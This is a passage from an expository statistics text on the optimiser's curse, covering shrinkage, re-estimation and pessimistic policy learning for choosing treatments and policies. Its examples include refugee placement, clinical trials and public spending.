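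They also re-evaluated the chosen placements with models trained on resampled copies of the data, a check that Ahani and colleagues had used in 2021 for another placement system. This reduced the false gain from boosted trees, though it was still large, and increased the false gain from the penalised regression. Inverse propensity weighting was right on average, but its estimates varied too much to be useful. If all 43 locations were the same size, only about 23 of the 1,000 refugees would have actually been placed in the location recommended for them.

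The 60% includes chance errors as well as extrapolation error, because the same boosted trees chose and evaluated the placements. Bastani and colleagues suspect that the bias was so large because these models are unstable. The simulation did not include evaluation models trained on entirely separate refugees, which would have shown how much of the false gain remains after sample splitting.

### The reply, and a randomised trial

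Bastani and colleagues say that their simulation does not prove the real placement algorithms ineffective. They sent their criticism to the 2018 team before publishing it, and the team began to produce estimates that don't depend on the outcome model. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. They re-evaluated the original American placements and made new ones for refugees who arrived in 2016. To avoid very large weights, some of their analyses pooled all locations that had each received less than 1% of refugees. The table gives four of their ten analyses. Gains are in percentage points over the actual employment rates, which were about 34%.

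| Placements | Model-based gain | Gain by weighting (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) |
| Original, small locations pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) |
| 2016 arrivals | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| 2016 arrivals, small locations pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) |

The model-based gain was lower than the weighted gain in six of the ten analyses and higher in four. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive their original results. They suggest that regularisation may have made their models underestimate the gain. If a model identifies which refugees suit which locations but underestimates how much the match matters, the placements will be good and the true gain will be larger than predicted. Regularisation created a false difference between two equal options in the ridge example, but it may have shrunk a real difference in the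 refugee data. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the true differences between options as well as on the method, so an analyst can't assume that a regularised model overstates the gain or that it doesn't.

The weighted estimates are too imprecise to show whether the model's projection is right. For the original placements, the interval runs from a slight loss to a gain of more than twice the model's figure, so it is compatible with the projection being almost entirely false. Four of the ten intervals for the weighted estimates include zero. The doubly robust estimates are somewhat more precise, but the interval for the original placements still includes zero (9.6 points, −4.5 to 23.6). The ten analyses also reuse much of the same data, so they are not ten separate confirmations.

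A Swiss trial provides stronger evidence. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) reports that the migration authority tested algorithmic placement on about 2,000 refugee cases between January 2020 and June 2023. The authority randomly gave each case either a recommendation from the algorithm or one that imitated existing practice, and neither the refugees nor the placement officers knew which kind it was. After 36 months, employment was 5.2 percentage points higher in the algorithm's group (95% interval 1.10 to 9.25), a relative gain of about 11%.

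The algorithm helped, but the relative gain was about a seventh of the 75% projected for Switzerland. An inflated projection is only one possible reason. Placement officers could overrule the recommendations, which would have diluted the effect. The trial's figures also imply that nearly half of the comparison group found work, and a higher starting rate makes the same absolute gain smaller in relative terms.

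## Shrinking estimates and re-estimating the winner on new data

Analysts can correct an inflated estimate before or after choosing a treatment. Shrinkage pulls every estimate towards a plausible value before the comparison, so it may change which treatment wins. With re-estimation, analysts keep the chosen treatment and estimate its value again, using patients whose outcomes did not influence the choice.

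### The posterior mean

Shrinkage starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how much benefit drugs of this kind tend to have. Suppose true benefits follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and a drug's estimate V is normally distributed around its true benefit μ with standard error σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of μ once we know V is proportional to

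exp[−(V − μ)² / 2σ² − (μ − m)² / 2τ²].

This is another normal curve. It peaks where (V − μ)/σ² = (μ − m)/τ², and solving for μ gives the posterior mean:

μ̂ = wV + (1 − w)m, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The weight w is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a very noisy one. Smith and Winkler recommend choosing the option with the highest posterior mean and treating that mean as the option's expected value.

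The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that this removes the expected disappointment. Let k be the drug with the highest posterior mean. The estimates determine k, and the expected true benefit of drug k given those estimates is μ̂ₖ by definition. The expected disappointment is therefore zero for every possible set of estimates, so it is zero on average. Choosing drug k is also at least as good on average as following the plug-in rule, since no drug has a higher expected benefit given the same estimates.

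This doesn't contradict Smith and Winkler's theorem, which holds the true benefits fixed and averages over repeats of the study. The new proof also averages over the true benefits, assuming they come from the prior.

### The thinly studied drug after shrinkage

In the three-drug example, drugs A and B each have a true benefit of 5, estimated with a standard error of 1, while drug C has a true benefit of 3, estimated with a standard error of 5. With a prior mean of 4 and a prior standard deviation of 2, the weight on the estimate is 4/5 = 0.80 for A and B but only 4/29 = 0.14 for C. An estimate of 5.6 for drug A shrinks to 5.3, and an estimate of 8.7 for drug C shrinks to 4.6, so A now ranks above C.

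Over many repeats, C's posterior mean averages 3.86, and the higher of the other two averages 5.25. The difference averages −1.39 with a standard deviation of 0.95, so C has the highest posterior mean in about 7% of repeats.

| Rule | C wins | Average reported benefit | Average true benefit | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 31% | 6.6 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Highest posterior mean | 7% | 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.4 |

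Some overestimation remains because these are three particular drugs, whereas the proof averages over many sets of drugs drawn from the prior. Shrinkage also makes the thinly studied drug, C, less likely to be chosen when it is exceptional. If C's true benefit were 8, the plug-in rule would choose it 68% of the time and the posterior-mean rule only 23%. Under this prior, about one drug in 44 is at least that good.

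If all the estimates are equally precise and share a prior, w is the same for each, so the ranking doesn't change. Shrinkage then corrects the reported benefit without changing which drug patients get.

### When the prior is wrong

The result depends heavily on the prior. With a prior standard deviation of 20 instead of 2, the estimates hardly shrink and drug C wins 30% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2 but a mean of 8, C wins 91% of the time, because its estimate moves most of the way to 8 while the estimates for A and B, which rest on more data, stay near 5. Shrinkage favours a thinly studied drug whenever the prior mean is higher than its rivals' estimates. Ranking by a lower confidence bound, by contrast, always puts a drug at a disadvantage for having a more uncertain estimate.

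*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests that people's priors are usually too wide to remove the optimiser's curse completely. Analysts can instead estimate the prior from the results for many similar options, a method called empirical Bayes. Three drugs are too few for this, and the method can fail even with many options. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, used data from 50 American commuting zones to simulate choosing neighbourhoods where poor children later earn more. Empirical Bayes with a normal prior reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Its intervals contained the true value from 1% to over 80% of the time, depending on the zone, and did worse on average where the true effects were further from a normal distribution.

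Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their method has less bias and better interval coverage than existing methods, even when the modelling assumptions are badly wrong. Their real-world tests were at Meta Platforms, so how well the method performs on medical data is an open question.

### Shrinking the results of clinical trials

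The thousands of past trials are an obvious source of a prior for a trial that compares one treatment with a control. After estimating how much Cochrane trials exaggerate treatment effects, van Zwet and colleagues proposed shrinking new results according to the distribution of effects in those trials. Van Zwet, Tian and Tibshirani then evaluated the method in *Evaluating a shrinkage estimator for the treatment effect in clinical trials*, using the way Cochrane reviews group trials of the same treatment. The shrunken estimates had smaller errors, less bias in the size of the effect and better interval coverage than the usual ones, both across all trials and among the statistically significant ones alone.

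In *Meta-analysis with a single study*, van Zwet, Wiȩcek and Gelman (2025) fitted the prior for a similar estimator to 18,368 trials from 1,635 meta-analyses. They measured effects in standard deviations of the outcome, with binary outcomes converted to a comparable scale. Most effects were small, with a median size of 0.28. Under this prior, a trial estimate of 0.7 with a standard error of 0.7 shrinks to 0.24, and the probability that the treatment helped the trial's patients at all is 72%.

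To measure performance, the team built a synthetic copy of the database. They drew true effects from the fitted distribution, added noise according to each real trial's standard error, and compared both kinds of estimate with the true effects.

| | Usual estimate | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error, all trials | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Typical error, significant trials | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Average overestimate of the effect's size, significant trials | 0.21 | −0.01 |
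| 95% intervals containing the true effect, significant trials | 90% | 95% |

Doctors who treat new patients need the average effect across similar settings, which can differ from the effect in one trial. The usual interval from a significant trial contained the true average only 63% of the time, while the shrunken interval contained it 94% of the time.

The simulated effects came from almost the same distribution as the prior, so the table shows how shrinkage performs under nearly ideal conditions. The team also tested shrinkage on the real trials, using the other trials in the same meta-analysis as an independent estimate of the average effect. They judged it much better than the usual approach, but the usual estimate was more accurate for treatments whose true effects were large.

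The size of the correction also depends on which earlier trials are used to derive the prior. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) derives one from 178 results of placebo-controlled phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually precede a drug's approval. This prior divides a just-significant estimate by only 1.15 and weaker ones by about 1.2, whereas the prior from all Cochrane trials divided the estimate of 0.7 by nearly 3. An analyst has to judge which earlier trials a new one resembles, and that judgement can determine most of the correction.

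With a prior centred on zero, shrinkage never reverses the sign of an estimated effect, so the arm that looked better in a two-arm trial still looks better. Shrinkage can still change the decision if the treatment has side effects that only a large enough benefit would justify.

### From phase 2 to phase 3

Drug developers are more likely to take a drug from phase 2 to phase 3 when its phase 2 estimate is promising. Phase 2 trials are typically small and their estimates imprecise, according to *Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions*. *Perspectives on prevention of type 1 diabetes and heterogeneities*, a review of diabetes prevention, cites evidence, for instance from rheumatology, that measured efficacy is lower in phase 3 than in phase 2. About 45% of phase 3 studies fail, according to *Optimal designs for phase II/III drug development programs*,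 which discounts the phase 2 result when planning both trials. Selection is unlikely to explain all of these failures, since phase 3 trials may enrol different patients and measure different outcomes.

Shrinking an estimate can change how large the next trial needs to be. Suppose a drug raises recovery by 10 percentage points in phase 2, with a standard error of 5, and comparable drugs have a mean effect of 3 points with a standard deviation of 4. The phase 2 estimate gets a weight of 16/41, so the posterior mean is 3 + 0.39 × 7 = 5.7 points. A phase 3 trial with 80% power to detect a 10-point effect would have only about 36% power to detect a 5.7-point effect. Raising the power back to 80% would take about three times as many patients.

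When phase 2 compares several treatments, the prior can be estimated from their results. *Empirical Bayes estimation of the selected treatment mean for two-stage drop-the-loser trials* does this with data from both stages of a trial. In its simulations, the new estimators tended to beat an earlier one that used only first-stage data, but there was no proof that they always would. *Estimation in multi-arm two-stage trials with treatment selection and time-to-event endpoint* found that such estimators did very well when all the treatments were equally effective. The estimators were more biased than the uncorrected estimate when the true effects differed widely, and adding treatments made this worse. The paper still recommends one of them unless large differences are expected, and notes that overcorrection may be welcome when overestimating a treatment is worse than underestimating it.

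### Penalised models of individual benefit

A system that recommends treatments for individual patients has to estimate how benefit varies with their characteristics. A simple model for this is

predicted outcome = a + βx + δt + γxt,

where t is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest. The predicted benefit is δ + γx. If the characteristics are centred on their averages, δ is the benefit for an average patient and the interaction coefficient γ describes how benefit changes with x. With many characteristics there are many such coefficients, and chance errors in them make some patients look as if they would benefit far more than others. A penalty on the size of γ pulls everyone's predicted benefit towards δ.

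*Comparing methods for estimating patient-specific treatment effects in individual patient data meta-analysis* (Seo, White and colleagues, 2020) compared five methods that shrink the interactions with two that don't. One of those two included every interaction, and the other used stepwise regression, which adds or drops interactions one at a time according to a criterion such as statistical significance. In simulated sets of trials with 50 to 100 patients each, the five shrinkage methods estimated individual benefit with less error than the other two in most scenarios. Seo and colleagues advise against stepwise regression, which has its own winner's curse because it keeps the interactions that happen to look strong.

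All five methods left the main effects β and δ unpenalised. Leaving them unpenalised would have prevented the false gain in Bastani and colleagues' ridge example, where the penalty split the effect of a health score between β and γ. With a penalty on γ alone, the model would have assigned the whole effect to β and correctly predicted no difference between the drugs.

Analysts often choose the strength of the penalty by testing how well the model predicts outcomes, but a model that predicts outcomes well can still predict benefit poorly. In *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*, Efthimiou, Hoogland and colleagues (2023) compared two deliberately incomplete models using 1,000 simulated patients. The model with the smaller error for outcomes (1.03 against 1.08) had the larger error for benefit (0.42 against 0.12), because it lacked an important interaction.

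Risk-based models restrict the differences between patients more severely. They summarise all the characteristics in a single number, the patient's risk without treatment, and let benefit depend only on that. *Estimating individualized treatment effects from randomized controlled trials* (Rekkas, Rijnbeek and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier simulation that compared this approach with models that include separate interactions. The interaction models often predicted the wrong amount of benefit, but where real interactions existed, they better separated patients who would benefit a lot from those who would benefit little.

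Rekkas and colleagues compared several risk-based models in 648 simulated scenarios. In their base case, a trial had 4,250 patients, 20% of untreated patients had the bad outcome, and treatment reduced the odds by the same proportion for everyone. A model that assumed this constant relative effect had a typical error of 0.9 percentage points of risk, against 1.4 for one that let the relative effect vary linearly with risk. When the relative effect did vary linearly, the errors were 2.7 and 1.5 points. When it followed a strong curve, they were 5.7 and 2.0. The more flexible model's error was thus slightly larger when the relative effect was constant and much smaller when it varied. In every scenario, though, benefit depended only on baseline risk, apart from a constant harm in some, so the study didn't test how these models perform when two patients at equal risk respond differently.

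### Estimating the chosen policy's value on other patients

The simplest form of re-estimation is to choose with one half of the data and evaluate with the other. As the refugee and dose examples showed, this removes the chance part of the overestimate but not the systematic errors that models fitted to the two halves can share. The doubly robust estimator, also called augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), corrects those errors with observed outcomes:

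V̂ = (1/n) Σ [ m̂(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) + 1{tᵢ = π(xᵢ)} · (yᵢ − m̂(xᵢ, tᵢ)) / ê(tᵢ | xᵢ) ].

The first term is the model-based estimate, and the second adds the weighted prediction errors for patients who received the treatment the policy assigns them.

If the analyst has fitted the policy, m̂ and ê on other patients, the bias of this estimate is

E[ (m̂ − m) · (1 − e/ê) ],

where m and e are the true average outcome and the true propensity for the treatment that the policy assigns. The bias is zero if either m̂ or ê is right. In a randomised trial the propensity is known, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the outcome model is. In hospital records both factors are usually somewhat wrong, but the bias is the average product of the two errors and is small if both are small. The formula cannot make up for unrecorded reasons behind the doctors' choices, or for a lack of overlap, since a patient type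 that never received the treatment contributes no observed errors.

The 200 patients from the first section can serve as held-out data for the policy "drug B for everyone". Suppose a model fitted to other data predicts that 70% of younger patients and 50% of older ones would recover on drug B, or 60% overall. Among the younger patients who took drug B, the 14 recoveries match the prediction. Among the ten older patients who took it, four recovered, one fewer than predicted. Their propensity is 0.1, so the missing recovery counts ten times, which lowers the total from 120 recoveries to 110 and the estimate from 60% to 55%. If the analyst had mistakenly put the older patients' propensity at 0.2, the correction would have been half as large and the estimate 57.5%.

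The correction relies on the same ten older patients as simple weighting, so the estimate is just as sensitive to a single recovery among them.

Splitting the data also leaves fewer patients for choosing the treatment. In the three-drug example, choosing on half the data raises drug C's chance of being chosen from 31% to 35%. Andrews and colleagues found a larger loss in simulations based on JOBSTART, an American trial of job training for school dropouts at 13 sites. When the best site was selected on half the data, the true effect at the chosen site was $514 lower in earnings over two years, a drop of more than 26%.

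If the chosen drug did worse than expected in the second half of the data and the analyst switched to whichever drug did best there, the estimate for the new drug would again be too high, because errors in the second half would have influenced the choice.

### Intervals that allow for the selection

Andrews and colleagues developed a correction that uses all the data both to choose the winner and to estimate its benefit. Suppose drug C wins with an estimate of 8.7 and the runner-up has 5.6. C would not have won with an estimate below 5.6, so given that it won and the runner-up had 5.6, its estimate follows a normal curve with everything below 5.6 cut off.

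The corrected estimate is the true benefit for which 8.7 would be the median of this truncated curve. With a standard error of 5, that is 4.8. The lower and upper ends of the 95% interval are the true benefits for which 8.7 would be at the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles. For drug C they are about −22 and 18, compared with −1 and 18.5 for the conventional interval. The lower end is so low because even a drug with a very negative benefit would have an estimate above 5.6 on the rare occasions when it won.

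This conditional interval contains the true benefit at least 95% of the time among the studies in which C wins, and likewise for each other drug. A less demanding aim is 95% coverage over all studies, whichever drug wins. Analysts can achieve this by widening the conventional interval enough to cover all three drugs at once, which gives −3 to 21 here. Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid, which applies the conditional method but keeps the resulting interval within a slightly wider version of this widened interval.

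In their neighbourhood data, the conventional estimates implied that children in the selected areas would grow up to earn 12.3 percentile points more than children in typical areas where families with housing vouchers lived. The hybrid estimate was 10.3 points and the conditional estimate 8.2, so both kept most of the estimated gain. The intervals averaged 1.1 points wide for the conventional method, 3.6 for the hybrid and 21.5 for the conditional.

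The correction is small when there is a clear winner. At JOBSTART's San Jose site, training raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, but when the government tried the programme at 12 other sites, earnings fell by $1,135 relative to the control group. The conditional and hybrid corrections for the winner's curse changed the San Jose estimate by at most $3, because it was so far ahead of the other sites' estimates. In simulations based on the trial, by contrast, the best site's estimate was too high nearly 90% of the time, typically by almost $2,000. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the programme's effect really did differ between the two studies, though they had to reconstruct the original standard errors from incomplete reports.

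These intervals rely on the estimates being unbiased before the selection, so they don't account for extrapolation error. They also don't change which treatment is chosen, so an analyst who reports drug C's benefit as 4.8, with an interval from −22 to 18, still recommends drug C.

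## Choosing by a lower confidence bound

The analyst can count uncertainty against a treatment to avoid recommending drug C on weak evidence. One way to do this, called pessimism, is to rank treatments by a lower confidence bound, a value that the true benefit exceeds with a stated confidence.

For a single drug with a normally distributed estimate, subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives a 95% lower bound. In the three-drug example, this takes 1.6 points off the estimates for A and B and 8.2 points off the estimate for C. The higher of the bounds for A and B averages 3.92, while C's bound averages −5.22. The difference has a standard deviation of 5.07, so C has the highest bound in 3.6% of repeats, whereas it was chosen in 31% under the plug-in rule and 7% under the posterior-mean rule. The average true benefit of the chosen drug rises from 4.4 to 4.9 extra recoveries per 100 patients, about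 as much as with shrinkage, and the analyst doesn't need a prior. But if C's true benefit were 8, the analyst would choose it only 21% of the time.

### Why separate bounds are not enough

The 95% confidence level applies to a drug that the analyst names before seeing the data. Choosing the drug with the highest bound favours drugs whose bounds are too high, so the optimiser's curse affects bounds as well as estimates. In the example, the chosen drug's bound is above its true benefit about 13% of the time, not 5%. Drug C is rarely chosen unless its estimate is far too high, and when it is chosen, its bound averages 5.6, although its true benefit is 3. With ten equally good drugs and equally precise estimates, the chosen drug's bound is too high 40% of the time.

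The remedy is to subtract enough from each estimate for all the bounds to hold at once. For 95% confidence, that takes 2.12 standard errors with three independent estimates, 3.2 with 74 and 3.8 with 625. When policies assign most patients the same treatment as one another, their estimated benefits have similar errors, so they need a smaller multiple than the same number of independent estimates.

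A standard error also measures only sampling error. In the straight-line dose example, unlimited data would shrink the standard error of the slope to zero, but choosing by a lower bound calculated from it would still select the highest dose, which is useless. To guard against extrapolation error, the bound has to depend on how many patients received the treatment, regardless of the standard error the outcome model gives.

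### A regret guarantee that depends on the best policy

Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, developed such a method for whole policies and called it Pessimistic Policy Learning. For every policy π in a fixed class, the analyst calculates an estimated value V̂(π) and an error bound R(π), then adopts the policy with the highest V̂(π) − R(π). With high probability, the error bounds must hold for all policies at once:

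|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ R(π) for every π in the class.

Let π̂ be the chosen policy and π* the truly best one. When the bounds hold,

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − R(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) − R(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2R(π*).

The outer inequalities follow from applying the error bound to π̂ and π*. The middle one holds because π̂ has the highest penalised estimate. Regret is therefore at most 2R(π*).

R(π̂) has dropped out, so the bound doesn't depend on how well the data cover the other policies. Under the same condition, the plug-in rule's regret is at most R(π*) + R(π̂), and the policy it picks may well have a huge error bound. For each of the three drugs, R is 2.39 standard errors, because these bounds have to cover errors in both directions. Pessimism then guarantees a regret of at most 4.8, while the plug-in rule guarantees only 14.3 if it picks drug C. Both guarantees are loose, since the largest possible regret in the example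 is 2.

The proof also works with any other policy in place of π*. If hardly anyone received the best treatments, but the data give good coverage of a policy that is nearly as good, the chosen policy will be at most slightly worse than that policy.

Jin and colleagues show that the pessimistic rule's regret shrinks roughly like √(d/(cn)) if every patient had a probability of at least c of receiving the treatment that the best policy assigns. Here n is the number of patients and d measures the complexity of the policy class. Kitagawa and Tetenov's guarantee for the plug-in rule has a similar form, but with c replaced by the smallest propensity of any treatment for any patient. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can guarantee a faster rate than the pessimistic rule.

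### How the penalty works

The error bound is a product, R(π) = β · U(π). U measures how imprecisely the data reveal the policy's value, and β allows for the number of policies under comparison. With outcomes between 0 and 1, the main part of U is

(1/n) √( Σ 1 / e(π(xᵢ) | xᵢ) ),

where e is the propensity of the treatment that the policy assigns to patient i. Jin and colleagues calculate this quantity, a version that counts only patients who actually received the assigned treatment, and a third term that is usually smaller. They use the largest of the three. None of them depends on an outcome model. The value estimates come from the doubly robust AIPW estimator.

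The 200 patients from the first section show the effect. The table lists all four possible policies, with values in percentage points and β set to 1.

| Policy | Estimated recovery rate | U | Penalised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug B for everyone | 55.0 | 19.4 | 35.6 |
| B for younger, A for older | 50.0 | 12.4 | 37.6 |
| A for younger, B for older | 45.0 | 16.8 | 28.2 |
| Drug A for everyone | 40.0 | 7.7 | 32.3 |

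The plug-in rule gives everyone drug B. The pessimistic rule gives drug B to younger patients and drug A to older patients when β is between about 0.7 and 2.1. With a smaller β it also gives everyone drug B, and with a larger β it gives everyone drug A.

The theorem requires a much larger β. With K treatments and a permitted failure probability δ, the minimum is

β = 10 √( 2 [ d log(nK²) + log(16/δ) ] ).

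The Natarajan dimension, d, is the largest number of patient types for which the class contains every way of choosing between two options for each type. It is 2 for the four policies in the table. With 200 patients and 95% confidence, β is 62, and the error bound for "drug A for everyone" is more than 400 percentage points. Even if that policy were the best, the analyst would need about 27,000 patients to bring the regret guarantee below 100 points, the largest loss possible.

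So the theorem is useful for showing which kinds of data make learning possible, but not for setting β in a typical clinical dataset. Jin and colleagues suggest cross-validation instead. The analyst learns policies with several values of β on part of the data and keeps the value whose policies do best on the rest. In Jin and colleagues' own experiments, β ranged from 0.1 to 15. These values are all below the theorem's minimum, so its guarantee does not apply to the results.

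The method also requires known propensities, so it suits randomised trials better than hospital records. Estimated propensities are least reliable for rare treatments, where a small error matters most. If the estimate is too high, the penalty is too small. Jin and colleagues did not extend their theorem to estimated propensities, explaining that the usual ways of controlling the estimation error assume good overlap for every treatment, the assumption they wanted to avoid.

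### Simulations and 33 converted datasets

In the simplest simulation, Jin and colleagues compared five options without any patient characteristics. When the best option had 90% of the data and the runner-up 1%, the plug-in rule often missed the best option because the runner-up's estimate was very noisy. The pessimistic rule largely avoided this mistake. When the best option had 10% of the data and a slightly worse one had 80%, the pessimistic rule chose the slightly worse one. When all five had equal shares of the data, the two rules did about equally well.

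They then simulated choices among ten treatments for patients with different characteristics. Choosing by the lower confidence bound did better than choosing by the highest estimate when the best treatments were common in the data. When coverage alternated between good and bad treatments, a small penalty for uncertainty helped but a large one did harm. When the best treatments were very rare, both rules did poorly.

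Other simulations used Thompson sampling, an algorithm that assigns treatments more often as they come to look better and gradually stops trying those that look worse. In one of these settings, the plug-in rule's policies got worse as the dataset grew, because the propensities of the inferior treatments kept falling.

The 33 real datasets come from OpenML, a public repository, and were made for classification, which means predicting a label. Jin and colleagues treated each possible label as a treatment, with a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one, plus some noise. They then used Thompson sampling to assign a treatment to each case. With β chosen by cross-validation, the pessimistic rule did better than the plug-in rule on many of the datasets. Its advantage was largest when Thompson sampling could reduce propensities fairly quickly, and the two rules did about equally well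 when propensities stayed high.

These tests are only indirect evidence about medicine. The characteristics and labels were real, but a simulated algorithm with known propensities chose the treatments, and every case had one option that was certain to be right. Clinicians' choices follow no known formula, and the differences between drugs are usually much smaller.

### Clipped weights

Penalising variance when learning from recorded decisions is an older idea. Adith Swaminathan and Thorsten Joachims proposed counterfactual risk minimisation in 2015. Their method weights outcomes by inverse propensities, limits very large weights (known as clipping), and penalises policies whose weighted outcomes vary a lot.

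Clipping makes estimates more stable but introduces bias. If the analyst limits weights to 5 in the example of the 200 patients, each recovery among older patients on drug B counts five times instead of ten, and the estimated recovery rate with drug B for everyone falls from 55% to 45%. Clipping is an unreliable way to add caution because the size of this reduction depends on an arbitrary limit, and if the outcome were coded as deaths, the same clipping would make the rarely given drug look safer. Jin and colleagues point out that, because of this bias, the regret guarantee may no longer depend on the best policy alone. Their method does not clip the weights and puts all the caution into the penalty.

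### A policy with a minimum value to report

A hospital adopting a new policy may want to know how much benefit it can count on. Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, designed a rule that chooses a policy and provides this figure in one step. It maximises

V̂(π) − k · s(π),

where s(π) is the standard error of the policy's estimated value. To find k, the analyst simulates normal errors for all the policies, with the same correlations as the real estimates, and records the largest error in each round, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these largest errors is k. In about 95% of studies, the chosen policy is then worth at least its penalised estimate, with no further correction for the selection.

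This guarantee assumes that the estimates are approximately normal and the standard errors are accurate. The theory covers both known and estimated propensities, provided that the estimation method satisfies these conditions. The conditions are hardest to meet when a value is estimated from few patients, which is also when pessimism matters most. With ten patients, for example, the normal approximation may be poor. The regret bound resembles the one for Pessimistic Policy Learning and depends on the standard error of the best policy or, if several policies are equally good, on the smallest of their standard errors.

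Chernozhukov and colleagues first applied the rule to public spending on American adults. The plug-in rule put the whole budget into a programme with an estimated benefit of $1.39 per dollar and a standard error of $1.11. The pessimistic rule put 97% into health insurance for single adults and the rest into job training. The insurance had an estimated benefit of $1.16 per dollar and a standard error of $0.04. Using the pessimistic rule lowered the budget's estimated benefit from $1.39 to $1.17 per dollar but raised the lower bound from −$2.06 to $1.04.

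They also re-analysed a randomised trial in Kenya of ways to help people save for preventive health products. The trial had 691 usable participants, and its five options and four types of participant, defined by sex and marital status, gave 625 possible policies. The plug-in choice had an estimated value of 890 Kenyan shillings of health spending per person and a lower bound of 100, while the pessimistic choice had an estimate of 587 and a lower bound of 366. The two policies made the same recommendations for men but reversed those for married and unmarried women. In a trial of sobriety incentives in India, the two rules chose policies with almost identical estimates and bounds.

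Since nobody knows the true values in these trials, Chernozhukov and colleagues treated the published estimates as the truth and simulated 10,000 sets of new estimates around them. They measured regret as a percentage of the best policy's value. The last two columns give the level that regret exceeded in 5% of the draws.

| Simulation | Average regret, plug-in | Average regret, pessimistic | 95th percentile, plug-in | 95th percentile, pessimistic |
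|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles vaccinations, India | 7.9% | 8.8% | 32.1% | 12.8% |
| Vaccinations per dollar, India | 1.7% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Health savings, Kenya | 15.9% | 28.1% | 33.9% | 41.5% |
| Sobriety incentives, India | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.5% | 2.2% |

The pessimistic rule reduced the worst losses in three of the four simulations but reduced average regret in only two. In the measles simulation, which had 74 treatments and a control, the plug-in rule usually did better. Its median regret was 2.1%, compared with 10.0% for the pessimistic rule, but its losses in bad draws were much larger.

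The Kenyan result is the least favourable to pessimism, partly because of how the simulation works. The policy with the highest estimate also had the largest standard error, so the optimiser's curse makes that estimate doubtful. The simulation treated the estimate, 890 shillings, as the true value, so the pessimistic rule did worse by avoiding that policy. The simulation also gave the 625 policies independent errors, although many share most of their assignments. This made the penalty larger than it would be with the real data.

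### Choosing a gain that a test can confirm

A new policy may be better than current practice even when there is too little data to show it. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) consider an analyst who fits an outcome model to training data and uses it to design a policy, which must then pass a test on held-out data. The test estimates the policy's gain over the behaviour policy by weighting the held-out outcomes, and the z-score is this estimated gain divided by its standard error. Their method finds the policies with the best combinations of expected gain and expected z-score, and the analyst chooses among them.

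Nearly all of these policies assign treatments partly at random. With one treatment and a control, the method starts from each patient's propensity (their probability of treatment in the data) and shifts it towards the option with the better predicted outcome. The shift is proportional to the predicted benefit divided by the variance of that patient's weighted estimate, and is capped so that the probability stays between zero and one.

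Suppose a trial gave a drug to half of its patients, and two equally large groups have the same predicted benefit, but the variance is four times as high in one group. The policy with the highest expected z-score gives the drug to everyone in the low-variance group and to 62.5% of the other. Giving it to everyone in both groups would raise the expected gain by 60% but lower the expected z-score by 20%.

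Bastani and colleagues tried this on data from a trial that compared 22 text messages encouraging flu vaccination with a control, among patients of an American pharmacy chain. They trained the model on 474,667 patients and held out 203,429. The model estimated that sending each patient the message with the best prediction would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. In the held-out data, the gain was 3.5% and not statistically significant.

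One inference-aware policy had about the same estimated gain, 3.5%, which was significant at the 95% level. It assigned a single message to just under half of the patients and randomised the rest. A more cautious policy had half that gain, significant at the 99% level, and chose among nine messages per patient on average. The model greatly overestimated the gains of these policies too, so the method doesn't remove the optimiser's curse from the predictions. Bastani and colleagues seem to have picked the two policies by their held-out results. If so, the stated significance levels are somewhat too favourable, because several policies had a chance to reach them.

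They also simulated refugee placement with three levels of benefit from matching people to locations. With no benefit, no policy passed the held-out test. With a small benefit, the plug-in policy failed the test, while inference-aware policies with similar gains passed at up to the 99% level. With a medium benefit, the plug-in policy narrowly passed at 95%, and the inference-aware policies again reached 99%.

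The four methods penalise uncertainty for different purposes:

| Method | What it maximises | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual risk minimisation | Estimated value with clipped weights, minus a variance penalty | No regret bound that depends on the best policy alone |
| Pessimistic Policy Learning | Estimated value minus R | Regret of at most 2R at the best policy, if propensities are known |
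| Policy Learning with Confidence | Estimated value minus k standard errors | A minimum value for the chosen policy, in large samples |
| Inference-aware optimisation | Expected gain, traded against expected z-score | An unbiased held-out test if propensities are known, but no regret bound |

### How much confidence to ask for

Chernozhukov and colleagues use a 95% confidence level throughout but say no penalty size is universally right. In the three-drug example, subtracting one standard error gives drug C a 10% chance of being chosen, and subtracting 2.12 standard errors reduces that to 1.5%. A higher confidence level gives a safer minimum to report but makes the choice depend more on precision and less on estimated benefit.

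They also prove that if a risk-averse decision-maker's beliefs about each policy's value follow a normal distribution, the best choice always maximises the expected value minus some positive multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is zero if only the average outcome matters. A hospital that has a reliable prior and cares only about average recovery should therefore rank treatments by posterior mean, without a further penalty. A lower bound is easier to justify when the hospital considers a harmful choice worse than an equally large missed benefit, or has no prior that it trusts.

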